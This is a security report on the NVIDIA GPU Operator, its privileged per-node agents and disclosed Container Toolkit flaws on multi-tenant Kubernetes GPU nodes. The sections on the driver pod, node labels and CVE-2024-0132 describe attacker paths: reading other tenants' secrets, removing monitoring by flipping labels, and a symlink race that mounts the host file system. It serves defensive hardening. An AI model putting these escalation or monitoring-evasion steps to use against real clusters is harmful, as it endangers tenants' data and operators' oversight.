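# The NVIDIA GPU Operator, drivers and monitoring agents as an attack surface on shared Kubernetes nodes

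## GPU nodes, tenants and the agents that run with host privileges

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across a group of machines, and many organisations use it to train and serve AI models on graphics processors (GPUs). Before a Kubernetes machine can offer its GPUs to users, someone must install a kernel driver, reconfigure the software that starts containers and register the hardware. The NVIDIA GPU Operator automates this work by installing a set of helper programs on every machine with an NVIDIA GPU and keeping them running and up to date. Several of these helpers have nearly the same powers as the machine's administrator, and everyone whose work runs on the machine depends on them, including people who have no reason to trust each other. The helpers are therefore part of the machine's attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in.

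### Nodes, pods and the shared kernel

A node is one machine in a cluster. It may be a physical server or a virtual machine, and the cluster can be treated as a single entity, according to Google Cloud's introduction to the subject. People who use a cluster normally don't log in to its nodes. They submit a description of a pod, and the control plane, the central part of the cluster, picks a node for it. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs and consists of one or more containers that share a node and a network address. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Kubernetes overview* describes the kubelet as the program on each node that reads the container manifests and makes sure that the containers are running. The kubelet uses a container runtime, usually containerd or CRI-O, to start them.

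Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, which are named groups of pods, permissions and other records. A namespace divides the records and leaves the machines alone: pods from two namespaces can land on the same node unless an administrator arranges otherwise. (Linux has a separate feature of the same name, which gives a process its own view of part of the system. Container runtimes rely on it.)

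A container is a group of ordinary processes on the node. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, limits what those processes can see and use, but every container on the node calls the same kernel. A virtual machine boots its own kernel, on hardware that another layer of software presents to it. Any container on the node can therefore potentially reach a flaw in the host's kernel or in a driver inside it, while code in a virtual machine reaches the virtual machine's own kernel first. Some arrangements fall between the two, including sandboxing, which AWS's *Tenant Isolation* describes as running a pod's containers inside a very small virtual machine such as Firecracker, or on a kernel that itself runs as an ordinary program. Security researchers use the term "container escape" for when code inside a container gains control of the host.

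A Kubernetes object called a DaemonSet places the helpers on the nodes. According to Kubernetes' *DaemonSet* page, it runs a copy of a pod on every node, or on every node with a given label, and is typically used for log collectors and monitoring programs. The DaemonSet controller creates the pod automatically when a node joins the cluster or when an existing node gains the matching label. DaemonSet pods can also start on nodes that are not yet ready or that administrators have closed to ordinary work. Engineers often call these per-node helpers agents, but they are unrelated to AI agents.

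### Settings that open the host to a container

An ordinary container sees its own files, its own processes and a few harmless devices. Kubernetes has settings that remove those limits, separately or nearly all at once:

- `privileged` gives a container's processes nearly all of the host's root powers, including access to its devices.
- `hostPID` lets a process see every other process on the node and, given sufficient rights, inspect or stop it.
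- `hostIPC` lets a process use the shared memory and message queues through which programs on the host exchange data.
- `hostPath` makes a file, directory or socket of the host visible inside a container, so that a process there can read it and, unless the mount is read-only, change it.
- Linux capabilities divide root's powers into named pieces, so that a process can, for instance, load kernel modules (`SYS_MODULE`) or merely open a low-numbered network port (`NET_BIND_SERVICE`).

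A related setting, `hostNetwork`, attaches a pod directly to the node's own network interfaces.

A read-only mount of one log directory exposes little, but a mount of the host's whole file system gives a container close to full control of the host. The security company Elastic maintains a detection rule for pods that mount sensitive host paths. Elastic's *Kubernetes Pod created with a Sensitive hostPath Volume* explains that an attacker who has taken over such a container may read other containers' data or obtain the access tokens of more privileged pods.

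Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* sort these settings into three policy levels, which a cluster can enforce per namespace. The Baseline level forbids privileged containers, `hostPID`, `hostIPC`, `hostNetwork` and hostPath volumes, and lets a pod add only thirteen listed capabilities. The Restricted level also requires containers to drop every capability and lets them add back only `NET_BIND_SERVICE`. The Privileged level has no restrictions, and Kubernetes intends it for system and infrastructure software managed by trusted users. NVIDIA's installation guide tells administrators whose clusters enforce these levels to set the GPU Operator's namespace to Privileged.

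### What the GPU Operator installs, and in what order

In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that watches a configuration object and keeps adjusting the cluster to match it. NVIDIA's GPU Operator, introduced in 2019, works this way. Its configuration object is usually the ClusterPolicy, and the components that the GPU Operator deploys and manages are called operands.

First the GPU Operator has to find the GPUs. A supporting program, Node Feature Discovery, inspects each node's hardware and attaches labels to the node. NVIDIA's hardware carries the vendor number 10de, and a node that has such a device receives a label with that number in it. The operands' DaemonSets select nodes by labels, so plugging a new GPU server into the cluster is enough to bring the agents onto it. They then come into service roughly in this order:

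1. The driver container builds or fetches NVIDIA's kernel modules and loads them into the host's kernel.
2. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit installs software on the host that gives a container access to GPU devices and driver libraries as it starts.
3. The validator checks that the driver, the toolkit and the device plugin work, and it writes a status file for each so that dependent operands can start.
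4. The device plugin registers the node's GPUs with the kubelet under the name `nvidia.com/gpu`, so that pods can request them.
5. DCGM, NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager, reads health and usage data from the GPUs, and the DCGM exporter publishes the readings over HTTP for monitoring systems such as Prometheus.
6. The MIG manager sets up and changes hardware partitions on GPUs that support them.

Kubernetes creates most of the pods in this list at nearly the same moment, and the order comes from pods waiting for the components they depend on. In the sample output of NVIDIA's installation guide, the ages of the driver, toolkit, validator, device plugin and exporter pods differ by at most 17 seconds, while the pod for the CUDA check (a small test computation on the GPU) is about two minutes younger. Each waiting pod begins with an init container, a program that must finish before the pod's main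 program can run. According to NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the validator, the validator writes status files to the node's `/run/nvidia/validations` directory, where the other components check for the things they depend on. The validator's checks are spread through the sequence because it can test the driver early but has to wait for the device plugin before testing it.

Red Hat's article on running the Operator on OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes platform, calls building and loading the driver the cornerstone of the Operator's work. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide, the remaining operands come up only after the driver and toolkit pods have succeeded, so one failed driver pod can leave many others stuck in their initial state. The startup order has changed since the first release, which started the toolkit before the driver. Until recently, some operands could also start after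 a driver restart before the driver's libraries were available. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record a fix in version 26.7.1, which makes GPU operands wait until the driver has passed validation.

Some of the agents keep working after startup. The device plugin listens for hardware errors through NVML, the NVIDIA library that programs use to read a GPU's power, temperature, memory and utilization. If a GPU is faulty, the plugin removes it from the pool that pods can request. The exporter continues to publish metrics. It starts its own DCGM process by default, but administrators can instead run DCGM in a separate pod that the exporter reaches over the cluster's network.

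Clusters differ in how much of this they use. An administrator can switch off the driver container or the toolkit on nodes that already have the software, such as NVIDIA's DGX servers running the company's base operating system. Google's managed Kubernetes service has its own driver installer, also a DaemonSet, and Google Cloud's *Manage the GPU Stack with the NVIDIA GPU Operator* describes how to use it with the Operator. A GPU node without the driver container still needs NVIDIA's driver in its kernel.

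Since version 26.7.0, administrators can create a GPUCluster object instead of a ClusterPolicy. A GPUCluster allocates GPUs through Dynamic Resource Allocation, a newer Kubernetes mechanism, and a matching NVIDIA driver component instead of the device plugin. Both configurations include DCGM and its exporter, but a cluster can use only one configuration at a time. The newest release is 26.7.2. According to the *GPU Operators* page for RKE2, a Kubernetes distribution, NVIDIA still provides critical bug fixes and security patches for the 26.3 series, but none for 25.10 or earlier.

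### Who shares a GPU node

A tenant is a customer, team or user whose workloads share nodes or a cluster with others who do not trust them. The relationship can range from mildly to quite adversarial. Kubernetes' documentation on multi-tenancy gives the examples of a platform team that serves several internal "customers" and a software company that runs separate workloads for its paying clients. AWS advises cluster operators to assume that tenants who are allowed to create and manage their own namespaces run untrusted code.

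Google Cloud's overview of multi-tenancy lists lower management overhead and less resource fragmentation as advantages of sharing a cluster over giving every tenant its own. Shared clusters usually separate tenants by namespace, with policies on what each may do. Tenants still share the control plane and the cluster's extensions, controllers and add-ons, which the overview also lists. The GPU Operator is one of those add-ons, so tenants don't get their own copies. The Operator and its operands run in a single namespace that, according to NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, only cluster administrators need to access.

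Two tenants on one GPU node may hold different GPUs, as when a server with eight GPUs runs eight pods that each request one. They may also share a single GPU, and Red Hat's *Chapter 5. NVIDIA GPU architecture overview* lists several ways to do it. With time-slicing, workloads take turns on the same hardware. CUDA Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run work on the GPU at the same time. Virtual GPUs serve virtual machines. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions the hardware of a GPU such as the A100 into instances, each with its own compute units and memory, and Kubernetes can assign each instance to a different pod. MIG separates tenants only inside the GPU, so their containers still share one host kernel and one NVIDIA driver, and the same toolkit starts them all.

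### Three routes of harm

A tenant with only the right to run a GPU container may reach the host by exploiting one of the agents or the software an agent has installed. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs partly on the host, with host privileges, every time such a container starts, and the tenant chooses much of what is in the container. Once the container is running, its programs send requests to NVIDIA's kernel driver. An exploitable bug in the toolkit or the driver could let the tenant escape the container. From the host, the attacker could then go after other tenants' model weights, training data and credentials on that node.

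Anyone who controls the agents' configuration could choose the code that runs with host privileges on every GPU node in the cluster. The GPU Operator's settings include the registry, image name and version of the driver container. Administrators have good reasons to change these settings. RKE2's instructions, for instance, point the Operator to SUSE's registry for driver images that suit SUSE's operating system. An attacker who could write to the same fields, or replace the image in the registry, could have the DaemonSet run malicious code on existing GPU nodes and any that join later. The attacker might get this access through a stolen administrator's password, a service account with overly broad permissions or a compromised supplier, and would not need a GPU container.

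An attacker can also do harm just by reading metrics, without breaking into anything or running code on the node. A GPU's power draw, memory use and utilization vary with its workload, and the exporter publishes such readings for the GPUs on the node, whichever tenant is using them. Optional settings add the pod's labels or unique identifier to each reading. Someone who can reach the exporter's port, or the database that collects its output, might at least learn when another tenant is using a GPU and how heavily, and perhaps something about the kind of model that tenant is running.

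A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability in a shared catalogue. NVIDIA, cloud providers and scanning tools all use CVE-2024-0132, for example, to identify the same flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker can reach it, what access the attack requires and what damage it does. The vulnerability database OSV lists a score of 7.5, or "High", for a flaw in one packaged build of the GPU Operator. An attacker could exploit that flaw over the network, without an account, to disrupt the software but not to read or alter its data.

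## What the documentation and manifests show about host access

A manifest is the text file that defines a Kubernetes pod, including its access to the host. In the GPU Operator, the operands with the most host access are those that have to change the host before anyone can use its GPUs. NVIDIA states in its version 25.3 documentation that several operands, such as the driver containers and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, require `privileged`, `hostPID` and `hostIPC`. It says they need these settings to access the host's files and hardware devices, restart system services such as containerd, and load and unload kernel modules.

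An earlier version of the list, in NVIDIA's overview of the Operator, had a different third reason: to let users list every program on a GPU with `nvidia-smi`. This is the clearest argument for `hostPID`, because without it a process in a container cannot identify programs outside that container. Device access and kernel modules explain `privileged`. Neither version includes a separate reason for `hostIPC`.

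Root inside an operand is root on the host. Linux can map a container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, which limits what an attacker can do after escaping the container. NVIDIA's release notes for 26.3.1 list this mapping as unsupported for pods that request GPUs and for pods that the Operator manages. The toolkit's hook, a program that runs as a container starts, would run as the mapped user. It could not read the file that describes the container, so the container would fail to start.

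The table lists each component's host access, as shown in documentation, manifests and bug reports. These sources describe versions from 24.3 to 26.7, so a particular cluster may differ in the details.

| Component | Access to the host | Task that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver container | `privileged`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC`; parts of `/sys` and, on some systems, `/lib/modules` | Loading kernel modules |
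| Driver manager | Host file system at `/host` | Detecting an existing driver, preparing the node for a new one |
| Container Toolkit | `privileged`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC`; the runtime's configuration and socket | Installing GPU support, restarting the runtime |
| MIG manager | Host file system; runs a program on the host | Repartitioning GPUs, stopping and starting services |
| vGPU manager | `privileged`, `hostPID`; writes to `/sys` | Setting up virtual GPUs |
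| vGPU device manager | Host file system at `/host`, driver files | Applying virtual GPU and MIG settings |
| Validator | Host file system at `/host` | Finding and testing the driver and toolkit |
| Device plugin | The kubelet's directory | Registering GPUs |
| GPU Feature Discovery | A shared directory for feature files | Describing GPUs for node labels |
| DRA driver | The driver's root directory, by default `/` | Reaching NVML, devices and libraries |
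| DCGM exporter | One kubelet directory, read-only | Matching GPUs to pods |

### Operands that change the host

The driver container loads modules into the host's kernel, so it needs a large part of root's power. Red Hat describes the container's pod as privileged. A loaded module is part of the kernel, so the container's limits do not apply to it. The module can also outlast the container. Since version 26.3.0, a replacement driver container reuses the modules already on the node if the driver's configuration has not changed, which NVIDIA says cuts recovery from minutes to seconds.

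The driver pod's mounts depend partly on the operating system. Precompiled drivers on SUSE Linux need the host's `/lib/modules` directory. Before version 26.7.0, the pod also relied on a single file under `/sys`, the kernel's interface to hardware, that controls whether newly added memory comes into use automatically. The pod failed to start on kernels without that file, and NVIDIA fixed this by mounting a directory several levels up, `/sys/devices/system`. This exposes more files, although a privileged container can reach them in other ways. On servers with fifth-generation NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, the driver container also starts the services that manage those links.

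The driver manager runs as an init container before the driver. *GPU Passthrough Fails on a Host with a Pre-installed NVIDIA Driver*, from the open-source cloud platform Cozystack, traces how version 0.10.0 of the driver manager looks for an existing driver. The host's file system is available to it at `/host`, and it runs `chroot /host nvidia-smi`. The `chroot` command makes `/host` the top of the file system for the program it starts, so the host's own copy of `nvidia-smi` runs. If the command prints anything, the driver manager labels the node as having a preinstalled driver and exits. During an upgrade, the driver manager closes the node to new pods, can evict pods that use the node's GPUs and pauses other operands, so it needs rights in the Kubernetes API as well as access to the host.

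The toolkit installs its programs on the host, edits the container runtime's configuration file and restarts the runtime. On RKE2, an administrator gives it the paths to containerd's configuration and to its socket, the local endpoint programs use to send containerd commands. A process that can use the socket can make containerd start a container with any privileges, so access to the socket is roughly equivalent to root access.

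Errors in the toolkit's edits to the runtime's configuration can affect containers that don't use GPUs. Version 1.18.0 overwrote the line of containerd's main configuration file that imports other files, so containerd lost the settings in those files. NVIDIA fixed this in 1.18.1. Since 26.3.0, the toolkit can instead work as a plugin through the Node Resource Interface (NRI), a standard way for other programs to adjust containers as the runtime creates them. In this mode, it doesn't edit the runtime's configuration. The plugin is off by default, and NVIDIA's installation guide for 26.3.3 advises against using it in production.

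The MIG manager copies a program called `nvidia-mig-parted` onto the host and runs it there through `chroot`, so the program uses the host's C library instead of the container's. The program failed on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 because the host's library was older than the one NVIDIA had built it against. Changing MIG partitions can involve stopping and restarting host services, which a container can't ordinarily do.

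Two other components set up virtual GPUs. Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines* describes the vGPU manager's pod as privileged, with `hostPID`. An administrator can set a virtual GPU's profile from inside that pod by writing a number to a file under `/sys`. The vGPU device manager gained the MIG manager's access to the host's file system in July 2025. The code-testing service Coveralls (2025) reproduces the commit message, in which a Red Hat developer explains that the device manager would now also run the MIG manager's program, `nvidia-mig-parted`, which needs `/host` to start and stop services.

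### Operands that inspect and report

The validator, which checks the work of other components, mounts the host's entire file system at `/host`, according to the issue *nvidia gpu operator components require root permissions* on Repo1, the code-hosting service of the US Defense Department's Platform One software programme. The user who wrote the issue believes that the validator's checks need permission to read, write and execute there. The validator needs some of this access to search for the driver. Since version 26.7.0, it has looked for `nvidia-smi` in more places on the host, including `/usr/sbin` and `/opt/bin`, and followed symbolic links within the mounted file system. However, a search needs only read access, and the validator's status files need write access to one directory. The user also notes that someone would have to establish which paths the components really use before narrowing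 their access.

The Repo1 issue arose because Iron Bank, Platform One's collection of hardened container images, had built its versions of the Operator's images to run as an unprivileged user named `nvidia` instead of root. With version 24.3.0 on an RKE2 cluster, this caused permission errors in nine containers. The person who reported the issue fixed the errors by patching the init containers to run as root again, and asked Iron Bank to restore root in all the images.

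The driver container, toolkit and MIG manager were all switched off on that cluster, so even the lighter components depended on root. But the errors arose in the init containers, which do the waiting and checking, and the patch changed only those, so the failure doesn't show that each component's main program needs root. Some users have wanted less privilege, as in a 2024 request on NVIDIA's GitHub tracker to run as a non-root user and stop automatically mounting service account tokens, the credentials pods use to call the Kubernetes API.

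The device plugin and GPU Feature Discovery have narrower tasks. The plugin registers GPUs through the kubelet's directory on the host (`/var/lib/kubelet` by default). GPU Feature Discovery describes the GPUs to Node Feature Discovery through files in a shared directory or Kubernetes objects. Bugs in them can still change what tenants' containers receive. Version 26.3.3 fixed a regression in which the device plugin gave GPU containers every ibverbs device on the node. Programs use these devices to reach high-speed network adapters directly, and NVIDIA says the error exposed network interfaces not intended for the workload.

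Containers sometimes have access to parts of the host that their manifests don't request. In the Red Hat bug report *Nvidia GPU Operator*, a customer running version 25.3.0 of the Operator writes that penetration testers found a container with access to the socket of `nvidia-persistenced`, a host service that keeps the driver initialised. The customer had not mounted the socket. An attacker would still need a flaw in the service, or a harmful command that it accepts, to gain anything from the socket.

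The newer DRA driver replaces the device plugin in clusters that use a GPUCluster object. Kubernetes' *Helm chart values* for version 0.5.1 include a setting for the root directory of NVIDIA's driver, which the chart mounts into the DRA driver's containers. The default is `/`, the top of the host's file system. Where the GPU Operator manages the driver, administrators should set it to `/run/nvidia/driver`. Installing the driver directly on the host avoids the privileged driver container but may expose many more of the host's files to the DRA driver.

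The DCGM exporter can run with much less host access than the driver container. An older manifest for running it without the GPU Operator, GitHub's *dcgm exporter*, starts it as root inside its container but uses none of the three host settings that the driver container needs. It mounts only one host directory, the kubelet's `pod-resources`, as read-only. The exporter looks up which pod holds which GPU through a socket in that directory, so that it can attach the pod's name to each reading.

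Other features can give the exporter more access. Since 26.3.0, administrators can put the exporter's port on the host's network, and 26.3.1 extended that option to every operand. A feature for high-performance computing gives the exporter access to a host directory with files that match jobs to GPUs. In *Configure the DCGM Exporter (Kubernetes)*, Splunk tells users to disable the Operator's exporter and deploy another, because the built-in one supports neither `hostPID` nor a setting that keeps traffic on the local node. The second reason is out of date, since NVIDIA's guide now includes the traffic setting. The request for `hostPID` comes from Splunk, and users who follow its advice deploy an exporter that can see every process on the node.

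### An attacker in the driver pod and in the exporter pod

With `hostPID` and `privileged` set, an attacker who can run commands in a node's driver pod can list every process on the node and read the memory and environment variables of other tenants' programs, including passwords, access tokens and any model weights in main memory. The attacker can also enter the host's namespaces and act as root. Because the container has access to the host's devices, the attacker can mount the host's disk and read the tokens and secrets the kubelet has stored for other pods. The attacker could also load a kernel module to keep control after Kubernetes deletes the pod.

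The driver pod also has a service account, and its driver manager needs permission to label nodes, close them to new pods and evict running ones. All copies of a DaemonSet's pod use the same service account, so a token from one node is likely to work on the others. An attacker who stole it could disrupt GPU nodes across the cluster without breaking into them.

The `kubectl exec` command runs a program in an existing container. Anyone with permission to use it in the Operator's namespace can run commands in the driver pod as root on the node, without exploiting a software flaw. In NVIDIA's workaround for a driver problem on H100 GPUs, administrators run `nvidia-smi` this way.

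In an exporter pod built from the older manifest, the same attacker would be root only within the container and could not list the host's processes, load a kernel module or mount the host's disk. The exporter can still communicate with the GPUs, because NVIDIA counts monitoring agents among the "management containers" that need access to every GPU without reserving any. A flaw in the kernel driver might therefore give the attacker access to the host. The attacker could also see which pods hold which GPUs, read the metrics of every tenant on the node, and publish false metrics, for example to hide a cryptocurrency miner.

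Two settings, both off by default, extend this reach beyond the node. If an administrator has the exporter add either pod labels or pod identifiers to its metrics, the Operator creates a role called `nvidia-dcgm-exporter-read-pods`. The exporter's service account can then get, list and watch pods across the cluster. A pod's description includes its image, start command and environment variables, where users sometimes put passwords by mistake. NVIDIA offers a filter that limits which labels appear in the metrics, but it does not limit what the service account can read.

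### The Operator's permissions and its configuration

The GPU Operator itself needs broad permissions in the Kubernetes API because it creates most of the objects described so far. The Go package directory pkg.go.dev lists functions in the Operator's controller for DaemonSets, roles, role bindings, service accounts and security context constraints, which are OpenShift's rules on the host privileges a pod may use. Kubernetes normally stops a program from granting permissions it does not have, so to let the exporter read all pods, the Operator must either have that right itself or hold a special permission to grant rights it lacks.

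An attacker with the Operator's service account token could run code as root on every GPU node without breaking into an operand, because the right to create a DaemonSet in a namespace that allows privileged pods is enough. The configuration file attached to the Repo1 issue sets a preference for scheduling the Operator's pod on control-plane nodes, away from tenants' workloads. If the pod runs there, an attacker who escapes from a tenant's container on a GPU node would find the operands' tokens on that node, but probably not the Operator's. Managed Kubernetes services usually don't let customers run pods on control-plane nodes, so in those clusters the Operator has to run on one of the customer's nodes.

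On OpenShift, many administrators install the Operator through the Operator Lifecycle Manager (OLM), which runs with full administrative rights. According to Red Hat's *Creating policy for Operator installations and upgrades*, an operator's developers can specify any set of permissions, and OLM grants them by default. Red Hat advises administrators to audit operators before adding them and notes that the privileges an operator needs can change between versions.

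The ClusterPolicy determines what code runs with these permissions. It sets each operand's image and can set environment variables and command-line arguments for many of them. The configuration in the Repo1 issue also points to ConfigMaps, Kubernetes objects that store plain configuration data. One lists the package mirrors that the driver container uses, and another holds options for the kernel module. A user who can edit those ConfigMaps can influence a privileged container without changing the ClusterPolicy or the image, although package signatures may prevent the simplest attacks.

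NVIDIA advises allowing only cluster administrators into the Operator's namespace, which covers the ConfigMaps, pods and service account tokens there. The ClusterPolicy and NVIDIADriver objects exist outside any namespace, so administrators have to restrict access to them separately. The advice also depends on the Operator having its own namespace. NVIDIA's example commands create one, but if an administrator doesn't specify a namespace during installation, all the components go into `default`, where other users may be running ordinary pods.

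An NVIDIADriver object configures the driver for a chosen group of nodes. It sets the driver image, a node selector (the labels a node must have) and a driver type, which according to NVIDIA is a standard driver, a vGPU driver or a vGPU host manager. The example in NVIDIA's release notes uses about a dozen lines to put a given driver image on every matching node. An attacker who could create such an object might target only one tenant's nodes, which would be harder to notice than a change to the whole cluster.

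For virtual GPUs, the sample ClusterPolicy in Red Hat's *About using the NVIDIA GPU Operator* leaves blanks for the vGPU manager's registry and image name. The image the administrator enters there runs in a privileged pod.

A short change to a manifest can have the same effect as a new image. StarlingX, an open-source cloud platform, adapted an early version of the GPU Operator with OpenDev's *enablement support on starlingx cloud platform.patch*. In the original manifest, the privileged driver container starts NVIDIA's setup program. The patch makes the container start a shell that copies some files into place and then runs NVIDIA's program. StarlingX had a legitimate reason for the change, but any other shell commands added there would have run with the same privileges.

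### Node labels as controls

Anyone who can change the labels on a node can control which operands run there. The label `nvidia.com/gpu.deploy.operands=false` keeps all of them off a node. Similar labels control individual components, including the driver, the device plugin, the MIG manager, DCGM and the DCGM exporter. For the H100 problem mentioned above, NVIDIA tells administrators to set five of these labels to `false` so that the operands release the GPUs. Once `nvidia.com/gpu.deploy.dcgm-exporter` is `false`, the node no longer matches the exporter's DaemonSet, so Kubernetes removes the pod and the exporter's metrics for that node stop.

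An attacker could use the label to avoid monitoring. This requires permission to edit the Node object, which administrators and the driver manager have, but it doesn't require deleting a pod, entering the Operator's namespace or editing the ClusterPolicy. A kubelet can also change most labels on its own node, since Kubernetes reserves only certain prefixes and `nvidia.com` isn't one of them. An attacker with root on the node could kill the exporter instead, but its DaemonSet would restart it. Changing the label keeps the exporter off the node and looks like routine maintenance.

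Bugs have caused the same gaps without an attacker. Before version 26.3.2, a loss of contact with the Kubernetes API could leave a node labelled as paused for a driver upgrade, and its operands did not come back. Until version 26.7.1, the MIG manager could leave operands paused indefinitely if GPU programs failed to stop or the validator failed to restart. So if the exporter disappears from a node, an administrator can't tell from that alone whether the cause is an attack, maintenance or a bug.

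Besides stopping operands, labels can repartition a node's GPUs. The MIG manager partitions them to match the label `nvidia.com/mig.config`, and the value `all-disabled` removes the partitions. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* describes another label, `nvidia.com/gpu.workload.config`, which determines the software a node receives. A node with the value `vm-passthrough` receives the components for confidential containers, which run inside protected virtual machines, but it cannot run ordinary GPU containers. Changing either label on a busy node could interrupt tenants' work.

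Software writes many of these labels, so restricting users is not enough to control them. Version 25.10.1 of the GPU Operator had a known problem on nodes with SELinux, a Linux security system that restricts what each program may access. SELinux stopped GPU Feature Discovery from writing to the shared directory, so the label for MIG-capable GPUs never appeared and Kubernetes did not start the MIG manager. Someone who could write false features to that directory might also influence which operands Kubernetes starts.

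### Changes in privilege between releases

Version 26.7.0 of the GPU Operator restricted access to management CDI devices, which are for agents that need all of a node's GPUs. The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a standard format for telling a runtime which devices and files to add to a container. Only pods in the Operator's namespace can now request management devices, unless administrators list other namespaces. But the restriction works only with the NRI plugin, which is off by default. It also gives little protection if the Operator is in the `default` namespace, because every pod there can request the devices.

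Since version 25.10.0, agents that get GPUs without the plugin have had to request the `nvidia` runtime class, a named runtime configuration, and list the GPUs they want in the `NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` environment variable. This bypasses the normal allocation of GPUs, and NVIDIA recommends that only management containers use the variable.

Version 26.7.2 widened access on OpenShift. Pods that requested GPU sharing through MPS had been getting stuck at startup in clusters with a GPUCluster object and the relevant feature enabled. As part of the fix, NVIDIA runs the MPS control program under the DRA driver's service account and allows `hostPID` in that driver's constraint. The constraint only sets what pods may request, so a pod under it still has to request `hostPID`. The same release lets another component of the DRA driver run under any user ID.

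Other fixes added permissions that are minor compared with `hostPID`. They allowed GPU Feature Discovery to delete the objects in which it reports a node's features, and the Operator's cluster role to update event records. In all four cases, NVIDIA added the permission because something didn't work without it, and an administrator who reviewed only the first installation would have missed the change.

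### Similar agents from other projects

AMD's GPU Operator, which manages Instinct GPUs, also uses its own permissions to grant permissions to other components. According to AMD's release notes, it sets up the access rules for AMD's DRA driver on OpenShift, including the security context constraints. Its configuration object, the DeviceConfig, sets the DRA driver's image and command-line arguments. The default image has the tag `latest`, which the publisher can move to a new build at any time, so nodes may start running different code without any change to the cluster's configuration. NVIDIA's example NVIDIADriver object names a specific driver version.

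NVIDIA's Network Operator installs software for the company's network adapters, including kernel drivers that run from containers. NVIDIA's *Cloud Orchestration* puts the operator in its own namespace and recommends that administrators keep the default component versions, which NVIDIA has tested together. When a node runs both operators, two sets of agents load code into its kernel and can interfere with each other. On HGX B200 and B300 systems, a service in the GPU driver container keeps a kernel module in use, which blocks the network driver's update. NVIDIA's workaround is to run the GPU driver pod only while the label `network.nvidia.com/operator.mofed.wait` is `false`. The Network Operator sets the label to `true` during an update, and the GPU Operator then stops the driver pod. In clusters that use the workaround, whoever controls the Network Operator can therefore also stop the GPU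 driver pods.

Excessive permissions are a known problem in other Kubernetes software. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied them in 2022 and credits the managed Kubernetes services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Red Hat's OpenShift, and the network add-ons Antrea and Calico with tightening their access control afterwards. The list includes no GPU vendor, so it doesn't show whether the GPU Operator has the same problem. Administrators could examine the Operator's service accounts with `rbac-police`, Unit 42's open-source tool for finding powerful permissions in a cluster.

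Manifests don't always describe what a cluster is running. On OpenShift, version 26.3.0 fixed a bug where the exporter's pod ran under a different security constraint from the one the Operator had created for it. Even an accurate manifest shows how far an attacker could reach from inside a component, but little about how the attacker would get in. The driver manager, for example, has broad access to the host but, unlike the toolkit, takes almost no input from tenants.

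## Disclosed flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit acts with root privileges on files and settings that tenants choose, most of which arrive in a container image. Between September 2024 and July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed at least ten flaws in the toolkit. Three of them, CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23359 and CVE-2025-23266, could each let an attacker take over the node with a malicious image.

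### How a container gets its GPU

To start an ordinary container, containerd passes a description of it to runc, a small program that creates the container's namespaces, sets its resource limits and starts its main process. The toolkit inserts its own programs into this sequence. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, traced the steps on a machine running Docker:

1. Docker calls NVIDIA's program `nvidia-container-runtime`, which the toolkit has set as the default runtime.
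2. NVIDIA's program adds a hook to the container's description and passes the description on to runc.
3. runc begins to set up the container and then runs the hook on the host.
4. The hook calls `nvidia-container-cli`, which mounts the GPU's device files, driver libraries and tools into the container.
5. runc takes over again, applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the program in the image.

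The hook follows a standard of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body that defines how container runtimes work.

The hook runs after the tenant's files are in place, but before any of the tenant's programs start and before the container's restrictions are fully in force. It works from the host's side, where the container's file system is a directory, so a path that leads out of that directory reaches the host's own files.

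Most of the toolkit's mounts bring files from the host into the container, and the tenant has little influence over those. The CUDA Forward Compatibility feature instead uses files from the container image. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, and an image with a newer version of CUDA than the node's driver supports can carry its own compatibility libraries. The toolkit used to search the image's `/usr/local/cuda/compat` directory for files with suitable names and mount them in the container's normal library directory. It did this with root privileges on the host, using file paths from a directory that the tenant had filled. All three flaws that could give an attacker control of the node were in code for this feature.

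The toolkit also has a Container Device Interface (CDI) mode, which avoids the mounting code just described but still uses hooks for some tasks.

The table gives NVIDIA's severity scores and the first fixed versions.

| Flaw | Score | Problem | Fixed toolkit | Fixed GPU Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | A path could change after the toolkit had checked it | 1.16.2 | 24.6.2 |
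| CVE-2024-0133 | 4.1 | An image could create empty files on the host | 1.16.2 | 24.6.2 |
| CVE-2024-0134 | 4.1 | Symbolic links could lead out of the container | 1.17.0 | 24.9.0 |
| CVE-2024-0135 | 7.6 | An image could change a program on the host | 1.17.3 | 24.9.1 |
| CVE-2024-0136 | 7.6 | An image could reach host devices (non-default settings only) | 1.17.3 | 24.9.1 |
| CVE-2024-0137 | 5.5 | An image's code could run in the host's network namespace (non-default settings only) | 1.17.3 | 24.9.1 |
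| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | The fix for CVE-2024-0132 left a gap | 1.17.4 | 24.9.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | A privileged hook inherited the image's environment variables | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | 8.5 | A hook followed links supplied by the image | 1.17.8 | 25.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Something could change between check and use | 1.19.1 | Later than 26.3.1 |

### CVE-2024-0132: a path that changed after the check

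Wiz reported this flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on 25 September, according to *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024). It is a "time of check to time of use" flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it, so the program relies on an outdated check.

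Before mounting any libraries, the toolkit resolved each library path in the image, following any symbolic links (files that redirect to another path), and checked that the result stayed inside the container. It then mounted the libraries one after another. This was safe only if each path still led to the same place when its library was mounted. But a mount changes the file system, and Wiz built an image in which one mount replaced the contents of the directory that held the next library. This put a symbolic link leading out of the container where the toolkit had found an ordinary file. The kernel followed the link and mounted the host's entire file system inside the container.

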